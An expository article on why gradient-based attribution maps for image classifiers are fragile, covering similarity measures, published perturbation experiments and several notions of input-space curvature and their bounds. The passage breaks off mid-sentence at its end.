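# Input-space curvature and the fragility of neural network explanations

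## Attribution maps and how their fragility is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a network classified one picture as a cat and another as a dog. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are among the most widely used methods for trying to explain these outputs. An attribution map gives each input feature (here, each pixel) a number that estimates how much the feature mattered to the output for that picture. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the picture.

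Attribution maps can be fragile. A change to the image that is too small to see and barely affects the network's prediction can produce a completely different map. One leading explanation is curvature. Most maps are based on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, and if that gradient changes direction quickly as the input changes, two nearly identical images can have very different gradients. To test this explanation, researchers must first define "small change" and "different map". Both terms have several reasonable meanings, and the results depend on which ones researchers choose.

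Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used a pathology example to show why fragility matters. A network classifies an image as malignant, and the attribution map highlights one section, which a doctor might then choose to biopsy. If the map for a visually identical image, also classified as malignant, highlights a different section, the doctor has little reason to rely on either map.

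### From the network's output to a map

Write $x$ for the input, a vector of $n$ pixel values. The network computes a raw score $z_i(x)$ for each class $i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The predicted class $k$ is the one with the largest logit, and $g(x)$ is that logit. Its input gradient $\nabla g(x)$ is the vector of the $n$ partial derivatives $\partial g/\partial x_i$. Entry $i$ is the rate at which the logit changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. The slope is the length of this vector.

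Some researchers differentiate the log-probability $\log p_k$ instead of the logit. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j,$$

so the log-probability gradient describes how the score of class $k$ rises relative to a weighted average of all the scores. This can matter more than it seems to. Adding the same function of $x$ to every logit alters no probability at any input, yet it alters every logit gradient.

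Five constructions recur in the fragility literature. The formulas here follow Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*:

- Gradient: $h(x) = \nabla g(x)$.
- Gradient×Input: $h(x) = x \odot \nabla g(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
- Integrated Gradients: $h(x) = (x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla g(\bar x + t(x-\bar x))\,dt$. This averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$, often all zeros, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the displacement.
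- Guided backpropagation: the ordinary gradient computation, except that negative components become zero whenever the backward pass crosses a non-linearity.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): the predicted class starts with relevance 1, and the method divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. In the variant common here, the shares are proportional to activation times positive weight, $R_i^{l} = \sum_j \frac{x_i^l (W^l)^+_{ji}}{\sum_{m} x_{m}^l (W^l)^+_{ji\,\to\, jm}} R_j^{l+1}$, with a separate rule for the layer next to the pixels.

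The sum in the denominator runs over every unit $m$ that feeds unit $j$, and the arrow means that each term uses the weight $(W^l)^+_{jm}$.

For a linear model $g(x) = w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ at every input, so a Gradient map cannot be fragile. Gradient×Input gives $w_i x_i$, the exact contribution of pixel $i$ to the score, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result. These two methods differ only when the network is nonlinear. For example, a score that has levelled off has a gradient near zero even if the pixels that raised it were decisive. This saturation problem motivated averaging gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does.

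Before looking at the map, researchers usually add up the absolute values of the scores for the three colour channels at each pixel, then rescale the map so that its entries sum to 1. This removes the sign of each score and the overall magnitude of the map, which affects the comparisons below.

### Noise, worst case and chosen target

Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if someone can construct a second image that looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different map. Requiring only the same label is a loose condition, because the label can stay the same even if the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.4. The network is then no longer computing quite the same thing, so a changed map may be accurate. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues set the stricter condition that the whole vector of class probabilities must stay approximately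 constant.

Researchers then test for fragility in three ways. In the random-noise test, they add noise to the image and compare the maps before and after. The noise may be Gaussian, or it may randomly shift each pixel up or down by a fixed amount $\epsilon$. This tests typical behaviour, which matters when images come from an imperfect camera or scanner.

The worst-case test replaces chance with a search. Within a budget $\epsilon$ on the change to any single pixel, the search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the map furthest:

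$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label.}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the maps, such as how much relevance the originally most important pixels lose or how far the map's centre of mass moves. The search is approximate and can miss the true maximum, so a large value proves that the map is fragile, but a small value may only mean that the search was weak.

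In the target test the experimenter picks a map $h^t$ in advance and tries to reproduce it, by minimising

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $g$ now stands for the full output vector and $\gamma$ sets the weight on keeping it constant. This is a harder task than moving the map just anywhere. It is also the more worrying one in practice, since a map that has dissolved into speckle might put a viewer on guard, while a tidy map of the wrong object would not.

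Both kinds of search have trouble with networks that use ReLU, the activation function $\max(0,x)$. The logit gradient of a ReLU network is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. therefore search on a smoothed copy of the network, then check the perturbed image on the original.

### When are two maps different?

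Let $u$ and $v$ be two maps with means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$. The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) is

$$\mathrm{PCC}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\mu_u)(v_i-\mu_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\mu_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\mu_v)^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity, $u^\top v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, is the same expression without the subtraction of the means. Euclidean distance is simply $\|u-v\|$, and the mean squared error that some papers report is its square divided by the number of pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares means, variances $\sigma_u^2, \sigma_v^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ inside a small window:

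$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the division stable. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) compute SSIM in a 7×7 window around each pixel and average over the windows.

Even a four-pixel map shows how far these measures can diverge. The table compares $(4,3,2,1)$ with three altered versions. The SSIM calculation treats the four pixels as one window and omits the constants.

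| Measure | Reversed: (1,2,3,4) | Doubled: (8,6,4,2) | Raised by 10: (14,13,12,11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.67 | 1 | 0.95 |
| SSIM | −1 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Euclidean distance | 4.5 | 5.5 | 20 |

Reversing the map reverses the ranking of the pixels, and PCC falls to its minimum of −1. Cosine similarity is still 0.67, which looks like fair agreement. It cannot fall below 0 when neither map has negative entries. This is always true of maps made of absolute values, so a fairly high cosine similarity is weak evidence that such a map has changed little.

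Euclidean distance has the opposite defect. It is larger for the doubling than for the reversal, although a heat map scaled to its own maximum would look identical after doubling. Rescaling both maps to the same sum or length before comparing them removes this problem.

Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way does not change PCC, cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, so none of them accounts for how far an attribution has moved. If a single bright pixel moves one place to the right, from $(0,4,0,0)$ to $(0,0,4,0)$, PCC drops to −0.33 and cosine similarity to 0, although a viewer would hardly notice the difference on a real picture.

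A result on fragility therefore depends on the measure used, so two papers can examine the same pairs of maps and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### What the tests have found

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues tested how random noise affects attribution maps, using 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a small convolutional network called SqueezeNet. They computed Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that tracks changes in activation from a reference input. With random shifts of $\epsilon = 8$ per pixel (ordinary pixel values run from 0 to 255), the original and disturbed maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1000 most important pixels, for all three methods. The noise rearranged the fine detail but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, and it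 left their centre of mass roughly in place. Of the measures they used, the shift in the centre of mass best matched what people perceived as a change.

The noise result is real but easy to overinterpret. The worst-case searches give clearer evidence. They reduced both top-1000 overlap and rank correlation far more than noise did, without changing the label or significantly changing the confidence. The search that targeted the centre of mass produced the most visible changes. In one example where the search aimed at a chosen region, the map for a picture of a trailer truck moved onto a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. CIFAR-10 pictures, which are much smaller than ImageNet pictures, were also more resistant, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to the lower number of input dimensions.

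They also distinguished errors in the attribution method from changes in the network's behaviour, a distinction that later work sometimes loses. A Gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one point, and it may be correct at both the original picture and the perturbed one. On this view, the maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two points, so changing the network might be as good a remedy as changing the method.

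Dombrowski and colleagues later measured the effect of noise on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a small convolutional network. After they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, the average PCC between the original and new maps was 0.32 for Gradient, 0.44 for Gradient×Input, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP. At a fifth of that noise level, the average for Gradient was already down to 0.73. They chose the noise so that accuracy across the test set dropped only mildly, but some individual predictions may still have changed.

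These numbers do not establish that LRP is the safe choice. A method that returned the same map for every picture would score a perfect 1 for stability, and stability under random noise offers little protection against a deliberate search for perturbations that change the map.

The evidence for that comes from the 2019 manipulation experiment, in which Dombrowski and colleagues ran the target test on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They tested the five methods above and a sixth, pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. In each of 100 runs per method, they drew two pictures at random, used the map of one as the target, and perturbed the other until its map resembled the target. A picture of a dog, for example, ended up with a map resembling that of a cat picture.

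The perturbed maps came close to their unrelated targets for all six methods, including LRP, as measured by PCC, SSIM and mean squared error, so the result here does not depend on which of these measures is used. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001. Three other architectures (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) gave comparable results for Gradient maps, and the procedure also worked on LRP maps for CIFAR-10. The same paper proved a bound that relates changes in the Gradient map to the curvature of the network's level sets, and it proposed smoothing as a remedy.

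These results do not establish how common severe fragility is across networks, and recent measurements suggest that fragility varies a great deal. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) ran a worst-case search on gradients of the log-probability, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scaled both maps to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ for maps at an angle $\alpha$ and ranges from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.61, or roughly 35 degrees, for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It was 0.11, or about 6 degrees, for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and relates them through attention.

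The spread around the ResNet-50 average was 0.5, nearly as large as the average itself, so the maps barely change for some images and change a lot for others. The training learning rate also shifts the figure considerably. Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that the absolute values depend on how the search is set up. They trained their networks from scratch, replaced the transformer's usual smooth activations with ReLU, and left full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work, so neither 0.61 nor 0.11 is an estimate for the large pretrained models that most people use.

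## Which curvature is meant

The claim that curvature makes attribution maps fragile can't be tested until "curvature" has a single definition, because the word is used for several properties and a network can have a lot of one and very little of another. Papers on attribution maps sometimes use it for the size of a matrix of second derivatives and sometimes for the bending of a surface on which the network's score is constant. Neighbouring fields use it for the shape of decision boundaries and of loss landscapes.

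### The input Hessian and its two norms

The input Hessian $H$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives of the chosen output,

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla g(x+\delta) \approx \nabla g(x) + H\delta,$$

so the Hessian converts a change in the picture into a change in the Gradient map. In a linear model it is zero everywhere.

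$H$ is symmetric, so it has $n$ real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. A step along eigenvector $i$ changes the gradient by $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance, along that same eigenvector. Two numbers are in common use for the size of the whole matrix, the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm:

$$\|H\|_2 = \max_i |\lambda_i|, \qquad \|H\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} H_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

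The Frobenius norm is never the smaller of the two, and they are equal only when at most one eigenvalue differs from zero.

Researchers rarely compute the full matrix $H$ because it is so large. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs, so its matrix has over nine million entries, and the matrix for a 224×224 picture has over 22 billion. Researchers instead work with products $Hv$, which they can approximate by computing the gradient at $x$ and at $x + hv$ for a small $h$, then dividing the difference by $h$. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ and rescaling the result usually converges on the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, and that absolute value is the spectral norm. Averaging $\|Hv\|^2$ over random vectors $v$ estimates the squared Frobenius norm.

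The Hessian also depends on which output $g$ stands for. For the logits of a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere, with all the bending in the kinks between linear pieces. The log-probability of the same network does have a non-zero Hessian, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, because softmax is itself curved:

$$\nabla^2 \log p_k = \nabla^2 z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla^2 z_j - J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

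where row $j$ of $J$ is $\nabla z_j$. Inside one linear piece the first two terms vanish and the third remains. That third term need not turn the map at all. With only two classes, $k$ and $j$, the log-probability gradient inside a piece is always $(1-p_k)(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_j)$, a fixed direction with a varying length. With more classes the direction can turn, since the gradient is then a weighted mix of several such differences and the weights move with the probabilities.

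### How fast the gradient turns

Researchers usually rescale maps before comparing them, so the direction of the gradient matters more than its length. Let $s = \|\nabla g\|$ be the slope and $\hat n = \nabla g / s$ the unit gradient (the hat keeps it apart from $n$, the number of inputs). Write $D_u$ for the rate of change as the input moves in direction $u$. By the product rule,

$$D_u \hat n = \frac{Hu}{s} - \frac{\nabla g}{s^2}\, D_u s .$$

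Differentiating $s^2 = \nabla g^\top \nabla g$ gives $D_u s = \hat n^\top H u$. Substituting this in,

$$D_u \hat n = \frac{Hu - \hat n\,\hat n^\top H u}{s} = \frac{PHu}{s}, \qquad P = I - \hat n\,\hat n^\top .$$

Here $Hu$ is the change in the gradient. The projection $P$ removes the part of that change along the gradient, which affects only the gradient's length. The slope is in the denominator because a perpendicular change of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one.

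### Level sets and the "output manifold"

The level set through $x$ is the set of all inputs with the same score as $x$. It is like a contour line on a map, but with $n-1$ dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so $\hat n$ is its unit normal, and the surface bends wherever $\hat n$ changes direction.

Dombrowski and colleagues attributed fragility to the large curvature of the network's "output manifold". The term is easy to misread, because the surface they define is a level set of the output and lies in input space. They chose this surface because their manipulation keeps the output nearly constant, so the original and perturbed images lie on almost the same level set.

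The directions along the surface at $x$ are the vectors $u$ perpendicular to $\hat n$, and they form its tangent space. On that space the map $u \mapsto -PHu/s$, called the Weingarten map or shape operator, is symmetric and has $n-1$ real eigenvalues, the principal curvatures. Up to sign, they are the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to the tangent space, divided by the slope. For example, the level sets of $g(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$ are spheres, its Hessian is the identity, and its slope at distance $r$ from the origin is $r$. Every principal curvature is therefore $1/r$ up to sign, as expected for a sphere of radius $r$. Sign conventions differ between papers, but only the absolute values matter for fragility.

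Curvature in this sense has units of one over length, so its value depends on the units of the input. Storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every principal curvature by 255 without changing the network's behaviour on any picture. Curvatures from two papers aren't comparable unless their inputs are on the same scale.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, use a simpler ratio, which they call normalised curvature:

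$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \frac{\|H\|_2}{\|\nabla g\| + \varepsilon},$$

with a small $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero. In their work the output is the training loss. Their complaint about plain Hessian norms is that multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its Hessian too, although the function has become no less linear. Networks that resist adversarial perturbations tend to have small gradients, which by itself makes their Hessians small, and the plain norm can't tell whether such networks are also closer to linear. The ratio can.

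Normalised curvature, $\|H\|_2/s$, leaves out the projection $P$. Since $P$ never lengthens a vector, this ratio is an upper bound on how fast a unit step can turn the gradient, and on every principal curvature. For some functions the bound is very loose.

### Four small functions

Functions of two inputs are enough to pull these quantities apart. All the values below are for the origin. Start with

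$$f(x,y) = x + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,y^2, \qquad \nabla f = (1,\ \kappa y).$$

At the origin the gradient points along the $x$-axis with length 1. The Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $\kappa$, and its eigenvector points along $y$, tangent to the level set. The level set is the parabola $x = -\tfrac{\kappa}{2}y^2$, whose curvature at its tip is $\kappa$ in absolute value. After a step of 0.1 along $y$ the gradient is $(1,\ 0.1\kappa)$, so it has turned by $\arctan(0.1\kappa)$, which is 5.7 degrees for $\kappa = 1$ and 63 degrees for $\kappa = 20$. With $\kappa = 20$, a two-pixel map that attributed everything to $x$ at the origin now attributes twice as much to $y$ as to $x$.

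The step with $\kappa = 20$ raises the score by 0.1. To keep the score exactly constant, the input must also move back by 0.1 along $x$, which does not change the gradient because $\nabla f$ does not depend on $x$. The turning formula gives the rate at a single point, so it can be inaccurate over a whole step. At 20 radians per unit, a step of 0.1 would turn the gradient by 2 radians, or 115 degrees. The true turn is smaller because the gradient lengthens as it turns, and a longer gradient turns more slowly.

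Multiplying $f$ by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 and the slope by 10. The angles stay exactly where they were.

If the curvature lies along the other axis, as in $f = x + \frac{\kappa}{2}x^2$, the gradient is $(1+\kappa x,\ 0)$ and the Hessian is just as large as before. With $\kappa = 20$, a step of 0.1 along $x$ from the origin triples the length of the gradient but does not turn it, so a rescaled map does not change. The level sets near the origin are straight lines. However, a step of $-0.1$ carries the input past $x = -0.05$, where the slope is zero, and reverses the gradient. The gradient has no direction where it is zero, and near such points even a small Hessian can turn it quickly.

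Principal curvatures describe how the gradient turns only for steps along the level set, so they can miss rotation caused by other steps. For example, the function $f = x + \kappa xy$ has gradient $(1+\kappa y,\ \kappa x)$, and its level set through the origin is a straight line there, so the principal curvature is zero. With $\kappa = 20$, a step of 0.1 from the origin along $x$ leaves the level set, raising the score by 0.1 and turning the gradient by 63 degrees. Random noise need not stay on the level set, so $PHu/s$ for a general $u$ is the better guide to its effects.

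| At the origin, κ = 20 | x + 10y² | 10(x + 10y²) | x + 10x² | x + 20xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Hessian | 20 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Slope | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised curvature (ε = 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Level-set curvature (absolute) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest curvature of the graph (absolute) | 14.1 | 19.9 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Turn after a step of 0.1 along x | 0° | 0° | 0° | 63° |
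| Turn after a step of 0.1 along y | 63° | 63° | 0° | 0° |

Normalised curvature is the same for all four functions, even though the third function's gradient does not change direction under either step. The Hessian norm does worse because it differs between the first two functions, whose maps behave identically.

The row for the graph addresses a confusion in the literature. The graph of $g$ is the surface of points $(x, g(x))$ in a space with one extra dimension. If $g$ is height, the graph is the terrain and the level sets are the contour lines on a map. In an appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the level set with the graph and call the two locally equivalent. The third function is a counterexample because its level sets are flat but its graph is curved. Multiplying a function by a constant also changes its graph's curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues give the graph's curvature as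 $\lambda_i/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, but omit a further factor, $(I + \nabla g\,\nabla g^\top)^{-1}$, that Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derive in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. Without this factor, the graph curvature of the third function comes out as 14.1 instead of 7.1. The factor can only shrink the result, so the Hessian norm still bounds the graph's curvature, as Mehrpanah and colleagues claim. Their measurements of fragility don't use the formula.

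### Decision boundaries, loss landscapes and data

The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is also a level set, the set of inputs where the logit difference $F = z_i - z_j$ equals zero. The same formula gives its principal curvatures, with $F$ in place of $g$. The results don't carry over so easily, because the boundary lies at some distance from the picture being explained and the level sets of one logit needn't resemble those of a difference. For example, adding the same input-dependent term to every logit can bend each logit's level sets without moving any decision boundary.

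The decision boundary is often close to the input, but it can still be a poor substitute for the level set through the input. In an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within a distance of 0.25 for 98 of 100 test pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is still far by the standards of the examples above. If a level set bends like a circle of radius 0.05, we can infer little from its curvature at one point about how a surface five radii away bends.

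Published formulas for boundary curvature also differ. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) uses the projected Hessian divided by the slope, as derived above. Paiton and colleagues compare this formula with later versions. One omits the slope, so its "curvatures" grow with the logits. Another, which also appears in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), builds the projection from the raw gradient, $P = I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$. This is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. With a slope of 10, it multiplies the gradient direction by −99 where it should give zero. This may be only a notational slip, but coding the formula as printed will give wrong eigenvalues. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) deliberately uses the raw Hessian without the projection to save computation, so it mixes changes in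 the gradient's length with changes in its direction.

The curvature of the loss over the weights is measured in a different space from input curvature. Its Hessian has one row per weight, and the largest eigenvalue is the parameter sharpness studied in research on flat minima. Researchers in that field treat Hessian eigenvalues and principal curvatures as the same thing, which is correct at a minimum. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the two coincide for the graph of the loss wherever its gradient vanishes, because the correction factors that contain the gradient all become 1. The two can't be equated in the same way for inputs, because the input gradient, which the explanation map displays, is not zero at a typical image.

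The data manifold is the thin region of input space where natural images lie. Its shape depends on the world and the camera, so two networks trained on the same images share a data manifold even if their scores behave very differently. A perturbation can stay close to a level set and still leave the data manifold immediately.

### Random noise and the worst case

The random-noise test and the worst-case test depend on different norms. Take a perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$. If an adversary chooses its direction, the largest possible first-order change in the gradient is

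$$\max_{\|\delta\| = r} \|H\delta\| = r\,\|H\|_2 .$$

If chance picks the direction uniformly, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ is $(r^2/n)\,I$, so the root-mean-square change is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2} = \frac{r\,\|H\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

The ratio of worst case to typical case is therefore $\sqrt n\,\|H\|_2/\|H\|_F$. If the Hessian has $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, all equal in size, then $\|H\|_F = \sqrt m\,\|H\|_2$ and the ratio is $\sqrt{n/m}$. With 3,072 inputs and ten such eigenvalues, the worst-case change is about 17.5 times the typical one for perturbations of the same length. With a single non-zero eigenvalue, it would be about 55 times. If all 3,072 eigenvalues were non-zero and equal in size, the worst-case and typical changes would be the same, and an adversary would gain nothing by searching. Replacing $H$ with $PH/s$ gives the corresponding result for the direction of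 the gradient.

A network can thus look stable under noise and still be easy to manipulate, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has almost no component along the few directions of high curvature. The gap widens with the number of input dimensions. For a 224×224 colour picture and ten equal eigenvalues, the ratio is about 123.

The comparison assumes perturbations of equal length, but a perturbation can be long even when each pixel changes only slightly. For a picture with 3,072 inputs, the random shifts of 8 out of 255 per pixel that Ghorbani and colleagues used would have a total length of 1.7 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. That may be too long for any approximation based on the Hessian at the starting point, so heavy damage from this kind of noise doesn't show that the Hessian has many large eigenvalues.

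The evidence that only a few directions matter comes from decision boundaries. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* examined two networks at boundary points near natural images and found that the large majority of principal curvatures were close to zero, while the rest were clearly positive or negative. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 images, using networks with a smooth activation so that second derivatives exist. Curvature was notably larger within subspaces spanned by adversarial perturbations than within random subspaces. The difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks was also smaller in the random subspaces, so a test with random directions can understate how much a training method changes curvature. Neither result concerns the level set through the image itself. The figure of ten equal eigenvalues is only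 an illustration, and nobody has measured it.

The choice of norm also matters for training. Srinivas and colleagues penalise the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm used in earlier methods, because the spectral norm gives a tighter bound on the worst case. With ten equal eigenvalues, the Frobenius norm is 3.2 times the worst case, and with 3,072 it is 55 times.

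## Why high curvature permits unstable maps

Curvature is a rate at a single point. Fragility involves two points, the original picture and the perturbed one. An argument from curvature to unstable maps therefore has to add up the turning of the gradient over the whole distance between them. In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric version of this argument, which has four premises:

1. A Gradient map rescaled to length 1 is the unit gradient $\hat n$, so two rescaled maps differ only if $\hat n$ has changed direction.
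2. A manipulation keeps the score nearly constant, so the original and perturbed images lie on the same level set.
3. The unit gradient is the unit normal of that level set, and the principal curvatures are the rates at which it turns.
4. The total change in $\hat n$ cannot exceed its largest rate of turning multiplied by the distance travelled.

Therefore, if a level set bends only slightly, nearby points on it cannot have very different explanation maps. The weakest premise is that the manipulated input stays on the level set, since real manipulations change the score a little. The other premises follow from definitions and calculus.

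### The 2019 theorem

Let $p$ be the original image and $p_0$ another image on the same level set, inside a small ball around $p$. The network uses the softplus activation, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta t})$. Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues is

$$\|\hat n(p)-\hat n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\,d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on the part of the level set inside the ball. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ that stays on the level set. The middle expression is the curvature bound. I will call the right-hand expression the softplus bound because it contains $\beta$. It does not require measuring curvature.

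The proof runs as follows.

1. Differentiate the network twice. Every term in the result contains one second derivative of softplus, which is at most $\beta/4$, and first derivatives of softplus, which are at most 1. This gives $\|H\|_F \le \beta\tilde C$, where $\tilde C$ depends only on the weights.
2. Dividing the restricted Hessian by the slope gives the principal curvatures up to sign, so if the slope is at least $c$, then $|\lambda_{\max}| \le \beta\tilde C/c$, so $C = \tilde C/c$.
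3. Choose a curve $\gamma$ on the level set from $p_0$ to $p$ and integrate the change in the unit normal along it: $\hat n(p)-\hat n(p_0)=\int D_{\dot\gamma}\hat n\,dt$.
4. The curve's velocity $\dot\gamma$ is tangent to the surface, so the integrand has length at most $|\lambda_{\max}|\,\|\dot\gamma\|$. The integral is therefore at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the curve. This holds for every curve on the surface, and the shortest one gives the geodesic distance.

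The parabola-shaped level sets of $x+\frac{\kappa}{2}y^2$ show how tight the curvature bound can be. Along the level set from the origin to $y=0.1$, the unit gradient changes by 0.0996 when $\kappa=1$, almost exactly the bound of 0.1002. When $\kappa=20$, the change is 1.05 and the bound is 2.96, which is uninformative because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. The bound is so loose because it uses the maximum curvature throughout, while the actual curvature falls from 20 at the tip to 1.8 at the end of the path.

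The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Constant output.** Both images must have exactly the same score. Real manipulations only come close to this, so the theorem describes a slightly idealised attack.
- **A slope of at least $c$.** The softplus bound grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero.
- **A smooth activation.** The softplus bound becomes infinite as $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU. The networks under attack in the 2019 experiments used ReLU, so the theorem applies to the smoothed copies used for the search and not directly to the originals.
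- **A connected surface.** The part of the level set inside the ball must be in one piece, or there may be no route between the two images.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. The level set of $f(x,y)=x^2$ at height 0.0025 consists of two parallel lines, $x=0.05$ and $x=-0.05$. The lines have no curvature and are only 0.1 apart, but the gradients on them point in opposite directions. A signed map would show this reversal, which taking absolute values would hide.

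### Letting the output change

In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues dropped the requirement that the path stay on a level set. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from $x$ to $x+\delta$,

$$\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)=\int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt,$$

and therefore

$$\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|\le H^*L(\gamma),$$

where $H^*$ is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian over all inputs and $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path. (The printed length formula omits the dot over $\gamma$ that marks the velocity.) The score can change freely along the way. However, this bound covers the raw gradient, so a gradient that merely gets longer counts as a changed map.

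The bound holds for any path, and it is tightest for the shortest one, a straight line of length $\|\delta\|$. The raw gradient therefore changes by at most $H^*\|\delta\|$, and the bound no longer depends on geodesic distance.

We can recover a bound on direction as well. If two vectors both have length at least $c$, their unit vectors differ by at most the distance between the original vectors divided by $c$. Combining this with the straight-line bound and the Hessian bound from the 2019 proof gives

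$$\|\hat n(x+\delta)-\hat n(x)\|\le \frac{H^*}{c}\,\|\delta\|\le \beta C\,\|\delta\|.$$

This bound has the same constant as the softplus bound in Theorem 1, but it uses Euclidean distance instead of geodesic distance. The straight line is never longer than the geodesic, so this bound is at least as strong. It also requires a slope of at least $c$ only at the two endpoints and does not require a connected level set.

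Dombrowski and colleagues concluded from their theorem that very similar inputs can have drastically different maps when the geodesic distance between them is much greater than the Euclidean distance, as can happen on a curved surface. For the softplus bound, this is an artefact of measuring distance along the geodesic instead of the straight line. If the Hessian is small along the straight line between two inputs, the gradient can't change much between them, however long the geodesic is.

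Small principal curvatures do not guarantee a stable map. A level set shaped like a horseshoe, with its two ends nearly touching, can bend gently everywhere while the normals on either side of the gap point in opposite directions. A short step across the gap then reverses the map. The Hessian between the two ends is still large relative to the slope at the ends, because the gradient has to reverse within the gap.

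Suppose two maps are at right angles, so their unit vectors are 1.41 apart, and the images are 0.1 apart. If the geodesic distance is also about 0.1, some principal curvature must be at least 14. If the route along the surface has length 1, some principal curvature need only be at least 1.4. In both cases, the largest Hessian norm on the straight line, divided by the smaller of the two slopes, must be at least 14. It is therefore safer to infer the Hessian than the curvature from an observed change. Dombrowski and colleagues did not measure geodesic distances for their attacks, so we don't know how often long routes matter in practice.

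### Does high curvature actually produce instability?

These results are all upper bounds. They show that low curvature is enough for stability or, equivalently, that a map can change a lot over a short distance only if curvature is high somewhere. They do not show that a network with high curvature will have unstable maps.

High curvature can be harmless because the gradient changes only in length, as in the earlier example $x+10x^2$. It can also be harmless because it is confined to a very thin region. Consider

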